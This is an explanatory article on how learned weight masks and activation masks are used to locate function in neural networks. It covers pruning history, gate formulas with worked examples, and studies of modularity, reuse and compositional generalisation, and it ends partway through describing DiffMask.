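# Weight masks and activation masks as tools for locating function in neural networks

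## Background: weights, activations and how a mask is learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training so that the network performs some task. Inspecting the trained weights seldom reveals which of them matter for which ability. Masks are one way to find out. A researcher picks an ability, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject, and switches off as much of the network as possible without losing that ability. The mask is the set of numbers, usually 0 or 1, that determines which parts stay on.

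A weight mask has one entry for each stored parameter, while an activation mask has entries for the signals the network computes as it runs. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, use both kinds to locate function and train them in nearly the same way. It is less clear whether the two kinds find the same thing, partly because they are based on different ideas of what a part of a network is.

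### Weights and activations

Most networks consist of layers, and a basic layer computes

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and f is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. W and b stay the same once training ends. The network computes y, the layer's activations, afresh for every input. Each entry of y is the output of one neuron, or unit.

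A unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) has an activation of 2 on the input (2, 1) and 0 on the input (0, 1), but its weights, 2 and −3, are the same for both. Masking the weight −3 means setting it to zero. The unit then outputs 5 and 1 on the same inputs, and its output still depends on x₁ but not on x₂. Masking the activation means replacing the unit's output with another value, most simply zero, so that the output no longer carries any information about x₁ or x₂.

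### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

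Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. An MLP layer works on each position separately, through neurons like the one above, and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of each kind, with 12 heads in each attention layer.

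A neuron often stands for more than one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that corresponds to a direction in activation space. The directions then overlap, so reading one feature picks up interference from others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) also requires that a decoder of a stated kind can read each feature back within a stated tolerance. It points out that a neuron can respond to several features without superposition, when the feature directions are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

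### What it means to locate a function

Locating a function means claiming that some parts of a network cause a behaviour and the others do not. The basic experiment is ablation, which means switching a part off and observing the effect on the output. A subnetwork is whatever remains when a mask is applied. A circuit is a subnetwork proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023) make a similar distinction in *NeuroSurgeon*, a software toolkit for finding subnetworks. They call any subset of weights or neurons a subnetwork, but count it as a circuit only if it performs some high-level function.

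The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands a drink to somebody, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, or 1.1% of all (head, token position) pairs. They said such a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) still groups its tests under those three criteria.

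Faithfulness is how closely the subnetwork reproduces the full network's behaviour on the task. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. Wang and colleagues used the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averages 3.56 in the full model. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object that people do not use a language model by reading its raw scores and that outliers distort the average. They also reject comparing the two networks' predictions over the whole vocabulary, because a circuit for one task need not preserve the model's other behaviour. They use task accuracy instead, but accuracy can stay perfect while the margin behind each answer shrinks.

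Faithfulness is also different from good performance. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the intact model has a margin of 0.55 on one kind of prompt. A set of 79 heads running alone falls 0.28 short of that margin, while a larger set of 189 heads reaches 0.89, which is 0.34 above it. The larger set performs better but is slightly less faithful by this measure.

A faithful subnetwork may not be the only part of the network able to perform the task. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same nodes from both. Ideally they would have done this for every possible subset of the circuit, but there are far too many, so they sampled. Yu and colleagues use a simpler check, the complement test, which removes the subnetwork to see whether the rest of the network fails at the task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) ran the same check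 in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by inverting the weight masks they had learned to look for modules in small networks. They also expected the inverted network to keep performing the other tasks, but noted that this expectation only makes sense where the functions use entirely separate weights, since cutting out one function damages any other that shares its weights.

Density is the share of weights, units or edges (connections from one network part to another) that a mask keeps. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) searched HuBERT, a speech model, for the part that distinguishes voiced from unvoiced consonants. They kept 1.7% of the weights and 0.8% of the edges and got 96.9% test accuracy, compared with 94.1% for the full frozen model with a trained classifier on top.

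A weight mask can be very sparse without removing any units from the network. If a unit has 768 incoming weights, for example, a density of 1.7% leaves it about 13 of them on average. A density is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of the behaviour the subnetwork had to preserve. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) sets that standard in advance, measuring circuit size as the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that is at least 50% necessary and sufficient for subject–verb agreement. By that measure, the circuit shrank during roughly the first half of training even while performance stayed constant.

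### From pruning to masks

The idea of switching off parts of a network to see what they do predates transformers and comes from attempts to make networks smaller. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. So they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, where 1 means an ordinary unit and 0 an absent one, and estimated relevance from the slope of the error with respect to that coefficient. The coefficient stayed at 1 and was used only to compute the slope. They then removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated the process.

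A large weight is poor evidence that the network needs it. In one small test, four inputs had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0 with the correct output, so the first input alone was enough to solve the task. The learned connection strengths followed the correlations, but the first input had a relevance of 5.36 and the other three had negligible relevance.

*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) did something similar for single weights. It estimates the damage from deleting a weight w, which means setting it to 0 and holding it there, as ½hw², where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to w. The method could delete about 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters in a digit-reading network with almost no loss after retraining. The aims were smaller size, faster running and better generalisation. Mozer and Smolensky shared these aims but also listed understanding a network's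 behaviour as a purpose, so pruning was used for interpretation almost from the start.

Both methods score each part separately, with the rest of the network intact. The *Optimal Brain Damage* estimate assumes that the damage from many deletions is the sum of the damage from each. In the digit network this held for roughly the first 800 deletions, about a third of the network, after which the predicted and actual errors diverged. A researcher trying to locate a function usually wants to delete far more than that. Testing every combination is infeasible because N parts have 2ᴺ subsets. Learned masks avoid this search by adjusting all the coefficients together by gradient descent, which Mozer and Smolensky did not do.

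### Learning a mask, step by step

The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that only the mask can change.
2. Give every maskable item a real-valued score. Csordás and colleagues start each score at a value that keeps the item with probability 0.9.
3. At each training step, sample a nearly binary mask value from each score.
4. Apply the sampled mask, run the network on examples of the task and compute the loss, the number that measures how badly it did.
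5. Add a penalty that grows with the number of items kept.
6. Backpropagate the total into the scores: compute how a small change in each score would change the total, and move the scores in the direction that lowers it.
7. When training ends, threshold the scores to get a fixed mask of 0s and 1s.

Step 3 is awkward because a true on/off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow. There are two common ways around this.

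Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, introduced the hard concrete gate. They trained gates and weights together in order to prune networks, whereas interpretability researchers borrow the gate and leave the weights alone. Draw a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

s̄ = 1.2s − 0.1

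z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score is log α. The temperature β is a constant, and a low β pushes s towards 0 or 1. Since s never quite reaches either, the second line stretches it to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The gate z therefore has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and it has a nonzero slope in between.

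The penalty is the probability that the gate is not zero, summed over all gates, so it equals the expected number of items kept. For one gate this probability is

P(z > 0) = σ(log α − β log(0.1/1.1))

and a constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task loss.

Now take one gate with log α = 0 and β = 0.5. Four possible draws give:

| u | s | stretched | gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
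| 0.2 | 0.059 | −0.029 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| 0.8 | 0.941 | 1.029 | 1 |

The gate is non-zero with probability 0.77, so it is exactly 0 about 23% of the time. By symmetry, it is also exactly 1 about 23% of the time.

Suppose the draw is u = 0.7 and the task loss would fall by 0.5 if the gate rose by one unit. At this point the gate rises by 0.315 per unit of the score log α, so raising the score reduces the task loss at a rate of 0.5 × 0.315 ≈ 0.157. It also increases the penalty at a rate of 0.178, or 0.018 after weighting by λ = 0.1. The reduction in task loss is larger, so gradient descent raises the score. If the item had mattered only a tenth as much, the reduction would have been 0.016, slightly less than the weighted penalty, and the score would have fallen. On a draw of u = 0.8 the clamp is flat, so the task gradient is zero and only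 the penalty changes the score. Training averages these gradients over many draws, and each score drifts up or down depending on whether its item reduces the task loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

After training, the gate is computed without noise as 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1, again clamped. The gate is exactly 0 when the score log α is −3 and exactly 1 when it is +3. For scores between about −2.4 and +2.4, the gate is a fraction that the researcher still has to round.

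The second method is the Gumbel-sigmoid with a straight-through gradient, which Csordás and colleagues use. With a score l, a temperature τ and two uniform random numbers U₁ and U₂,

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

b = 1 if s > 0.5, otherwise 0

The network runs with b, so every weight is fully on or fully off during training as well. The backward pass ignores the rounding and uses the slope of s. A score of l = 2.2 corresponds to the starting probability of 0.9. If the draws are U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.6, then with τ = 1 the soft value s is 0.79, the network runs with b = 1, and the gradient is computed at s = 0.79. Csordás and colleagues prove that b equals 1 with probability σ(l) at any temperature τ.

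Louizos and colleagues avoided straight-through gradients because they are biased. Csordás and colleagues answer that each gradient path contains at most one straight-through approximation, so the errors do not build up from layer to layer. They also prefer strict 0s and 1s because a mask with intermediate values can rescale weights, and a network with rescaled weights may perform a different function from the one under study.

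A gate that suits compression may not suit interpretation. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, criticise hard concrete gates because sampling adds noise and leaves a mismatch between the random masks of training and the fixed mask of use, and because the range from 0 to 1 is too narrow. Their own gates involve no sampling and can take any value from 0 upwards. This is an improvement for producing a smaller model that still works well, but it is a problem for finding out what the original network was doing, because the gates can amplify parts of the network, which Csordás and colleagues set out to prevent. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, in *Break It Down* (2023), used another deterministic method, continuous sparsification, which gradually hardens a soft mask into a binary one. They chose it because it had given sparser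 and better-performing subnetworks than the sampling methods.

Researchers also choose the form and strength of the penalty. Csordás and colleagues penalise the sum of the scores themselves, which pushes every score down equally hard, however low it already is. Yu and colleagues, like Louizos and colleagues, penalise keep probabilities, which pushes less on scores that are far from zero. The penalty's strength, λ, matters at least as much as its form. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, hold λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half and then keep it constant. To locate a task in the network, they try four strengths and use the largest that keeps accuracy within 10% of full fine-tuning. A published density therefore depends on the search settings as well as on the network.

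Researchers can add further terms to the loss. Yu and colleagues include one that trains the complement, the network minus the circuit, to spread its predictions evenly over the possible answers, and Wei and colleagues use the same term. This makes a clean result on the complement test more likely but also weaker evidence, because the search was optimized to produce it.

### One procedure for both kinds of mask

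The seven steps work for anything that a gate can switch off. Cao and colleagues show this most directly by searching BERT, a language model with 72 weight matrices of 768 by 768 in its main body, at several levels of detail. There are about 42 million gates with one per weight, 55,296 with one per neuron, and 72 with one per matrix. The formulas are the same at every level, and only the number of weights that share a gate changes. Louizos and colleagues had already used shared gates, with one per neuron or image-feature map in all their experiments.

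Other methods put the gates on signals. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) uses hard concrete gates with one score per neuron. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), place these gates on input tokens and hidden states, and use a small extra network to compute the scores from the activations, so the mask can differ between inputs. Yu and colleagues use the Gumbel-sigmoid to mask both weights and edges in a single method. An edge mask cuts the connection between two parts of the network, so the receiving part loses the signal while other parts still get it.

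Masks differ in what the gate multiplies and what replaces the masked value. A gate z turns a weight w into zw, which is zero when z = 0. It turns an activation a into za + (1 − z)r, where r is a replacement value that the researcher must choose.

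## Weight masks: a component as a set of parameters

If θ stands for a network's trained weights and f(x; θ) for its output on input x, a network with a weight mask m computes

f(x; θ ⊙ m)

where every entry of m is 0 or 1 and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The inverted mask, 1 − m, keeps exactly the weights that m removes. A component, for this method, is the set of weights that the mask keeps. They need not lie in one layer or belong to the same neurons, and the set is the same for every input.

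*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* traces searches of this kind to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks able to match its accuracy. Csordás and colleagues applied masks to trained networks to find out whether these networks divide into modules. Earlier researchers had looked for modules by grouping units with similar activations or dense connections, which does not show what each group does. Csordás and colleagues instead chose a target task first, usually a subset of the network's training examples, and defined the module as the weights the mask kept for that task.

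### Units as wires

They masked weights because weights do the computing, while units may be only what they call "wires" that carry a signal. Their example is the LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input step by step and uses gates to control what it remembers. The current input and the stored state can both drive the same gate unit, each through its own weights.

Suppose task A needs a path from input x₁ through a hidden unit to output y₁, and task B needs a path from x₂ through the same unit to y₂. The two tasks' unit masks would overlap completely because both keep that unit, but their weight masks would not overlap at all because each path has its own two weights.

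Two identical adders in different parts of a network perform the same computation but share no weights. Overlap between weight masks therefore shows whether two tasks use the same copy of a component, not whether they use the same algorithm.

### What the method assumes

Masking weights makes sense only if functions reside in weights. Training stores weights, and they are the same for every input, so it seems right that a lasting ability must be in them somewhere. But this doesn't tell us how to divide them up. The computation that takes place also depends on the input. A ReLU unit that is off for some input passes nothing on, whatever its outgoing weights are, so the weights that matter change from one input to the next.

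Weight masks divide a network into single weights, which may be pieces of the wrong size or shape. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two tasks with no computational requirements in common. They removed one part of the network's activity and scored how selectively this harmed one task and spared the other. In networks with the tanh activation function, the score was 0.00 when the parts were sets of units. It rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the activation space, and to 0.47 when they also allowed axes that were not at right angles.

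Saha and colleagues removed activations, not weights, but the objection also applies to weight masks. Each entry of a weight matrix connects one unit to another, so a function that lies along a direction spread over many units will usually have its weights spread over many entries. The wires argument is a partial reply, because weight masks can separate two functions that share every unit, provided the functions don't also share their weights.

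A mask also treats a weight of zero as an absent weight. Take the unit from the previous section, ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), and suppose x₂ is usually close to 1. Setting the weight −3 to zero then usually raises the sum by about 3, much like changing the bias from 1 to 4. The unit now switches on far more often, and later layers receive values that were rare in training.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether masking changes the operation in this way. They applied a trained mask to only the early layers or only the late layers, and left the other layers whole. If masking had produced a different computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every configuration. The exception was a large network for adding two pairs of numbers, with its early layers masked. They suspect that this network combined several parallel routes to the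 answer, and that the mask removed the early part of some of them.

Finally, a weight mask keeps the same weights for every input of the task. If a network adds small numbers one way and large numbers another, the mask keeps the weights for both, and they look like one component. A researcher can train a separate mask on each kind of sum, since the method works for any subset of examples, but must first guess how to divide them.

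### Measuring overlap

Csordás and colleagues compare two masks with two measures. If A and B are the sets of weights that the masks keep,

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights both tasks use, divided by the number used by at least one of them. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same number by the size of the smaller set. Both are 0 when the tasks share no weights and 1 when they use identical sets, but they can differ when one task uses many more weights than the other. In one of the experiments below, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every addition weight, IoU would have been 1/3.8, or about 0.26, while IoMin would have been 1.

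Csordás and colleagues avoid relying on these numbers where they can, because nobody knows how much overlap to expect. Two random masks that each keep 10% of the weights would have an IoU of about 0.05. Overlap depends on the size of the network and the penalty for keeping weights. If the penalty is too weak, both masks keep unnecessary weights, which can make the tasks seem to share more than they do. To set the penalty, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full task, raise the penalty until accuracy starts to drop, and then lower it slightly.

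They trust accuracy more. A mask trained on task A should fail on task B if the two use different weights, and the complement test described earlier should leave accuracy on B intact if A's weights are used only for A. Both tests show what the weights do for the network without requiring an assumption about how much sharing is normal.

### Arithmetic and permuted digits

Csordás and colleagues used two arithmetic tasks to test whether networks use different weights for different functions, which they call specialisation, and the same weights for the same function, which they call reuse.

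In the first task, two networks added or multiplied two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input naming the operation. One was an LSTM and the other was a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 units. Both operations used the same input and output units, which makes it easy to share weights, so separate weights would be evidence of specialisation. In both networks, the masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between. When the feedforward network kept only its addition weights and received a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers instead. The LSTM tended to produce a number that was neither the sum nor the product.

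In the second task, double addition, the network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. Each pair had its own input and output units. An efficient network would use one adder for both sums. A feedforward network can't use the same adder twice in a single pass, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the other inputs to zero. The masks for the two pairs hardly overlapped in either kind of network.

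Inverting the masks gave these accuracies:

| Task and network | Weights removed | Accuracy on the removed task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double addition, feedforward | first pair | 20% | 94% |
| Double addition, feedforward | second pair | 21% | 92% |
| Double addition, LSTM | first pair | 2% | 100% |
| Double addition, LSTM | second pair | 2% | 99% |
| Add or multiply, feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
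| Add or multiply, feedforward | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Add or multiply, LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |
| Add or multiply, LSTM | multiplication | 2% | 1% |

In the double-addition task, each network could lose one adder and keep the other almost intact. Even an LSTM that received the pairs one after the other, and so could have used the same adder twice, kept 96% to 99% accuracy on the remaining pair.

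Part of this separation is unavoidable, because the pairs have different input and output units. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inverted masks in the hidden layers only, and gave the input and output layers a mask trained on the full task. The feedforward network reached 62% to 63% on the remaining pair and 7% to 8% on the removed one. When they left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy rose to about 90% on both pairs, including the pair whose hidden weights they had removed. They do not explain why the input and output layers make such a difference, but they suggest that the hidden layers contain several subnetworks that can each add. If so, a mask can find one of these subnetworks and miss the others.

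To check whether the method can find shared weights, they edited a trained feedforward network by hand, copying the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other so that the hidden layers could not tell the pairs apart. The new masks overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers. A network with one shared adder is therefore possible, and the method can detect it, but ordinary training did not produce it.

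The third experiment used permuted MNIST, a series of tasks in which a network classifies handwritten digits after their pixels have been scrambled, with a different fixed scrambling for each task. Only the first layer needs to change between tasks, since it can undo the scrambling, so the later layers could in principle be shared completely. Csordás and colleagues trained weights and masks together on 11 scramblings in turn, froze the weights each task had used and reset the first layer every time. Sharing in the later layers stayed below 20% while the network had free weights. It rose once a layer had filled up, most clearly in the small output layer. Starting the masks with a strong preference for old weights also produced substantial sharing in the later layers.

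### Harder tasks and image classes

A network that learns reusable operations should be able to combine them in new ways. In SCAN, a benchmark for this ability, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training set contains "jump" only on its own and the test set contains it in combinations.

Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all the commands, so both networks could solve the whole problem. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the restricted training set. Other commands in that set still use "twice", so a general rule for "twice" should survive the masking and still work for "jump". But the masked networks did much worse on the new combinations. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half of the weights that produce the action JUMP. Csordás and colleagues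 conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than general rules.

Another explanation is possible. A network could have a general rule for "twice" and weights that connect the word "jump" to that rule. The examples in the restricted training set never require those weights, so the penalty would delete them, and the masked network would fail even though the original had used a rule.

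They found the same pattern in transformers trained on problems from the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level text questions. The problems covered addition and subtraction, linear equations, differentiation, sorting, and collecting terms. For all five kinds, a mask trained on easy problems lowered accuracy on hard ones, although the same mathematical rules apply to both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard set may include some easy problems, which a network can solve without the weights specific to hard ones.

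The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more masks that each left out one class. They kept the output layer's mask fixed so that no class lost its output unit. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple convolutional network (which applies the same small filters across the whole image) and by close to 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the aeroplane weights, the network often labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which tend to have similar blue backgrounds.

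They take this as evidence that each class depends on its own feature detectors. That may be right, but training a mask on nine classes also favours removing any weight that pushes images towards the tenth, since such a weight can only cause errors. Some of the removed weights may have influenced the choice between classes without detecting anything specific to aeroplanes. The result also depends on how the network was trained. Without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, the simple network's drop was roughly 30% to 40% smaller.

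### Do networks specialise without reusing?

Csordás and colleagues conclude that typical networks specialise but do not reuse. Their evidence for specialisation is weaker than their evidence against reuse. With addition's weights removed, the feedforward network still scored 69% on multiplication, but the LSTM scored only 6%. Removing multiplication's weights ruined both operations in both networks. The researchers acknowledge that the separation was limited. The difference between the masks may also partly reflect how many more weights multiplication needs.

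Weight masks may also make networks look more specialised than other measures do. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks from two groups of 100 neurons and varied the number of connections between the groups. Each group received a different handwritten digit. To measure specialisation, they trained a mask to select 5% of the weights for identifying one digit, then counted how many of those weights lay in the group that received it. They compared this measure with one based on retraining the output weights and another based on correlations between activations.

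All three measures rose as the connections became fewer, which is encouraging for the method. But the mask measure was already rising substantially when about 11% of the possible connections remained, while the other two rose only when fewer than 1% remained. Béna and Goodman also chose the 5% figure so that the mask measure would reach its maximum in the sparsest networks, so the exact values mean less than the trend.

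Specialisation also seems to depend heavily on training. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules with a penalty on the size of the weights. They silenced each weight in turn to see which rules it affected, then kept only the weights that mattered most for a given rule. Without the penalty, the selected sets were large and did not fully preserve their rule. With it, much smaller sets performed their own rule nearly as well as the full network did, and did worse on the others. In the last block of hidden weights, a score measuring how concentrated influence was on single rules rose from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.883 with a strong one. The early layers stayed largely shared. Lepori and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they repeated the addition and multiplication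 experiment in a two-layer transformer, where the masks overlapped almost entirely in the first layer's MLP and very little in the second's.

The evidence against reuse is stronger. It comes from both double addition and permuted MNIST, and the hand-edited network shows that the masks would have revealed a shared adder. The cause is still uncertain. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a network to route data to a shared module, because the same weights have to move the data and transform it. But their networks also had plenty of spare capacity, so they had little need to share one adder. Sharing on permuted MNIST increased when capacity ran out, and the researchers report that networks too small for their task tend to share more weights. It seems safest to apply the result only to networks with spare capacity, trained on narrow tasks with no reward for using fewer weights.

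Later studies found reuse in language models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, the Mary and John task described above and one about the colours of objects, shared about 78% of the attention heads in their circuits. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because an attention head contains many weights, and two tasks could share a head while depending on different weights inside it. A head can also just pass information along. After reviewing studies of this kind, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) advises against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting, which fits the mixed evidence here.

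Shi and colleagues also connected extracted sets of weights in a new way and recovered a composite computation without retraining. The learned parts were therefore reusable, although the researchers had to do the rewiring themselves.

### Masks for the steps of a task

*Break It Down* (2023) criticises the SCAN experiment because Csordás and colleagues masked for subsets of commands but did not search for subnetworks that perform the operations themselves, such as a general "repeat". The study therefore asked whether a network trained only on a combined rule has separate weights for the rule's parts.

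The networks had to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. The researchers trained a mask for one part of the rule, such as "inside". They tested the subnetwork it selected on sets where the odd image broke only the "inside" part, and on sets where it broke only the "contact" part. If the network handles the parts separately, the "inside" subnetwork should do better on the "inside" sets, and the network with that subnetwork removed should do better on the "contact" sets. They ran the test on two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and on BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, with rules about grammatical agreement.

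The subnetworks passed in all 16 combinations of network, rule and part, with differences significant at the 1% level. In the removal test, the difference was significant at the 5% level in only 8 of the 16. The weaker removal result matters because a subnetwork that performs one part of a rule may still be one of several places where the network performs it. Three of the six ResNet50 results also did not differ significantly from those of untrained networks.

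Even the positive removal results need some caution, because the selection method favours masks that make the network look modular. For every network and part, the researchers tried 24 settings of the mask search. Among masks with at least 90% accuracy on their own task, they kept the one whose removal best separated the two parts. They chose it on validation data and reported results on test data, which guards against lucky scores but doesn't remove this bias.

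In ResNet50 networks trained on "number" and "contact", *Break It Down* describes "contact" as a small, modular subnetwork and "number" as more diffuse. The removal results support the difference in modularity, but the mask sizes do not support calling "contact" small, since in two of the three networks its masks kept 6 to 8 million weights while the "number" masks kept fewer than 0.7 million. Apparently, a function that occupies many weights can still be easy to remove cleanly, and one that occupies few can be hard to remove because the rest of the network can replace it.

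The researchers measured overlap in only one network, where the masks for the two parts had an IoU between 0.03 and 0.32, depending on the layer. Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more reliable in BERT-Small, but the researchers saw no such benefit in the image networks. These results are reasonable evidence that some networks keep some steps of a task in largely separate weights, though a researcher still has to know which steps to look for.

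### Masks and new sentence structures

Kumon and Yanaka (2025) reversed the SCAN design in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained the mask on the new combinations to see whether the network contained a part that could already handle them.

Kumon and Yanaka trained a small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese, and another to convert English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "broke a cup on the table". They then tested whether the networks could handle such phrases attached to an indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or a subject ("the friend in the room broke a cup"). They trained hard concrete masks on some of these new sentences and tested the masks on others.

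| New position of the phrase | Task | Full network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Translation | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Indirect object | Logical formulas | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Subject | Translation | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Subject | Logical formulas | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The masked networks still scored between 94% and 99.8% on ordinary sentences. In SCAN, removing weights made the network worse at new combinations, but here it made the network better. The two results are compatible if a network contains several partial solutions and the training examples determine which of them the mask keeps.

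To find out how the better subnetwork worked, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from its activations, using a method that removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a chosen feature. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries reduced accuracy on the indirect-object sentences almost to zero, so the subnetwork depended on syntax. But when they erased only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects, which a rule-based solution would need, the subnetwork still got many of these sentences right. They conclude that its solution is partly non-compositional, meaning that it does not consistently build the answer from the sentence's structure. In translation, the non-compositional part appeared early in training and changed little after about 200 of the 500 epochs (passes through the training data), while the part that used syntax kept improving.

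These masks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in most layers, so they do not locate the ability very precisely. The results on the subject sentences also raise doubt about whether the masks located an existing ability. The full translation network got none of these sentences right, and the masked network got 57% right (standard deviation 18.8 points over three runs) only after the mask was trained on sentences of the same kind.

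## Activation masks: a component as a signal that can be replaced

An activation mask leaves a network's weights alone and overwrites some of its signals as it runs. If h is a list of activations, the mask turns it into

h′ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

where b is a list of replacement values. Here m = 1 marks a unit whose activation the researcher replaces and m = 0 leaves the unit alone, the reverse of the convention for weight masks. With h = (3, 7), m = (0, 1) and b = (0, 5), the result is h′ = (3, 5). The second unit still computes 7, but no later part of the network receives it.

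The experimenter must choose where in the network to apply the formula and what to use for b. Weight masks require neither choice, because each weight has one place in the network and deleting it always means setting it to zero.

### Choosing where to mask

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, but each position has its own activations. An activation mask can therefore turn off an attention head at one token and leave it on at the next, which a weight mask can't do. This matters when one head does different jobs at different positions. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) discusses an example from a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Researchers who had analyzed the model's circuit by hand found that one head had two functions, at different token positions.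 To save time, Conmy and colleagues' automated search treated each head as a single unit across all positions, so it could not separate the two functions.

The researcher also has to choose the size of the components. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* trains masks at several levels together, from whole blocks down to single neurons, with a separate penalty for each level. Training then determines the size, although the researcher still sets the penalties.

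Using an activation mask to locate a function means assuming that units or heads are meaningful parts, that replacing a signal removes its information and changes nothing else, and that the effect on the output shows what the part does.

Some direct evidence counts against treating neurons as separate parts. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* looked for neurons that let a language model reproduce private details from its training data. The researchers had to switch off about 3.5% of the neurons to bring this recall close to zero, but the model's accuracy on other text began to fall once they passed 2%. Some of those neurons were evidently also used for other knowledge, as we would expect from superposition.

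### A separate mask for each input

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* introduced DiffMask, which predicts a new mask for every input. The usual way to explain a prediction is to delete as many words as possible without changing the answer, and DiffMask was a response to a problem with this method.

Suppose a network reads a string of digits and decides whether there are more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, a search can delete everything except a single 8 without changing the answer, because one 8 still outnumbers zero 1s. But the network had to count all the 8s and 1s to answer correctly in general. A digit the network used may be unnecessary once the answer is known, which the paper calls hindsight bias.

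DiffMask limits the information available when choosing the mask:

1. Run the network on the input and record its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each position, up to some layer.
2. At each layer so far, a small classifier reads the hidden states up to that point and votes to keep or mask each token. One vote to mask is enough.
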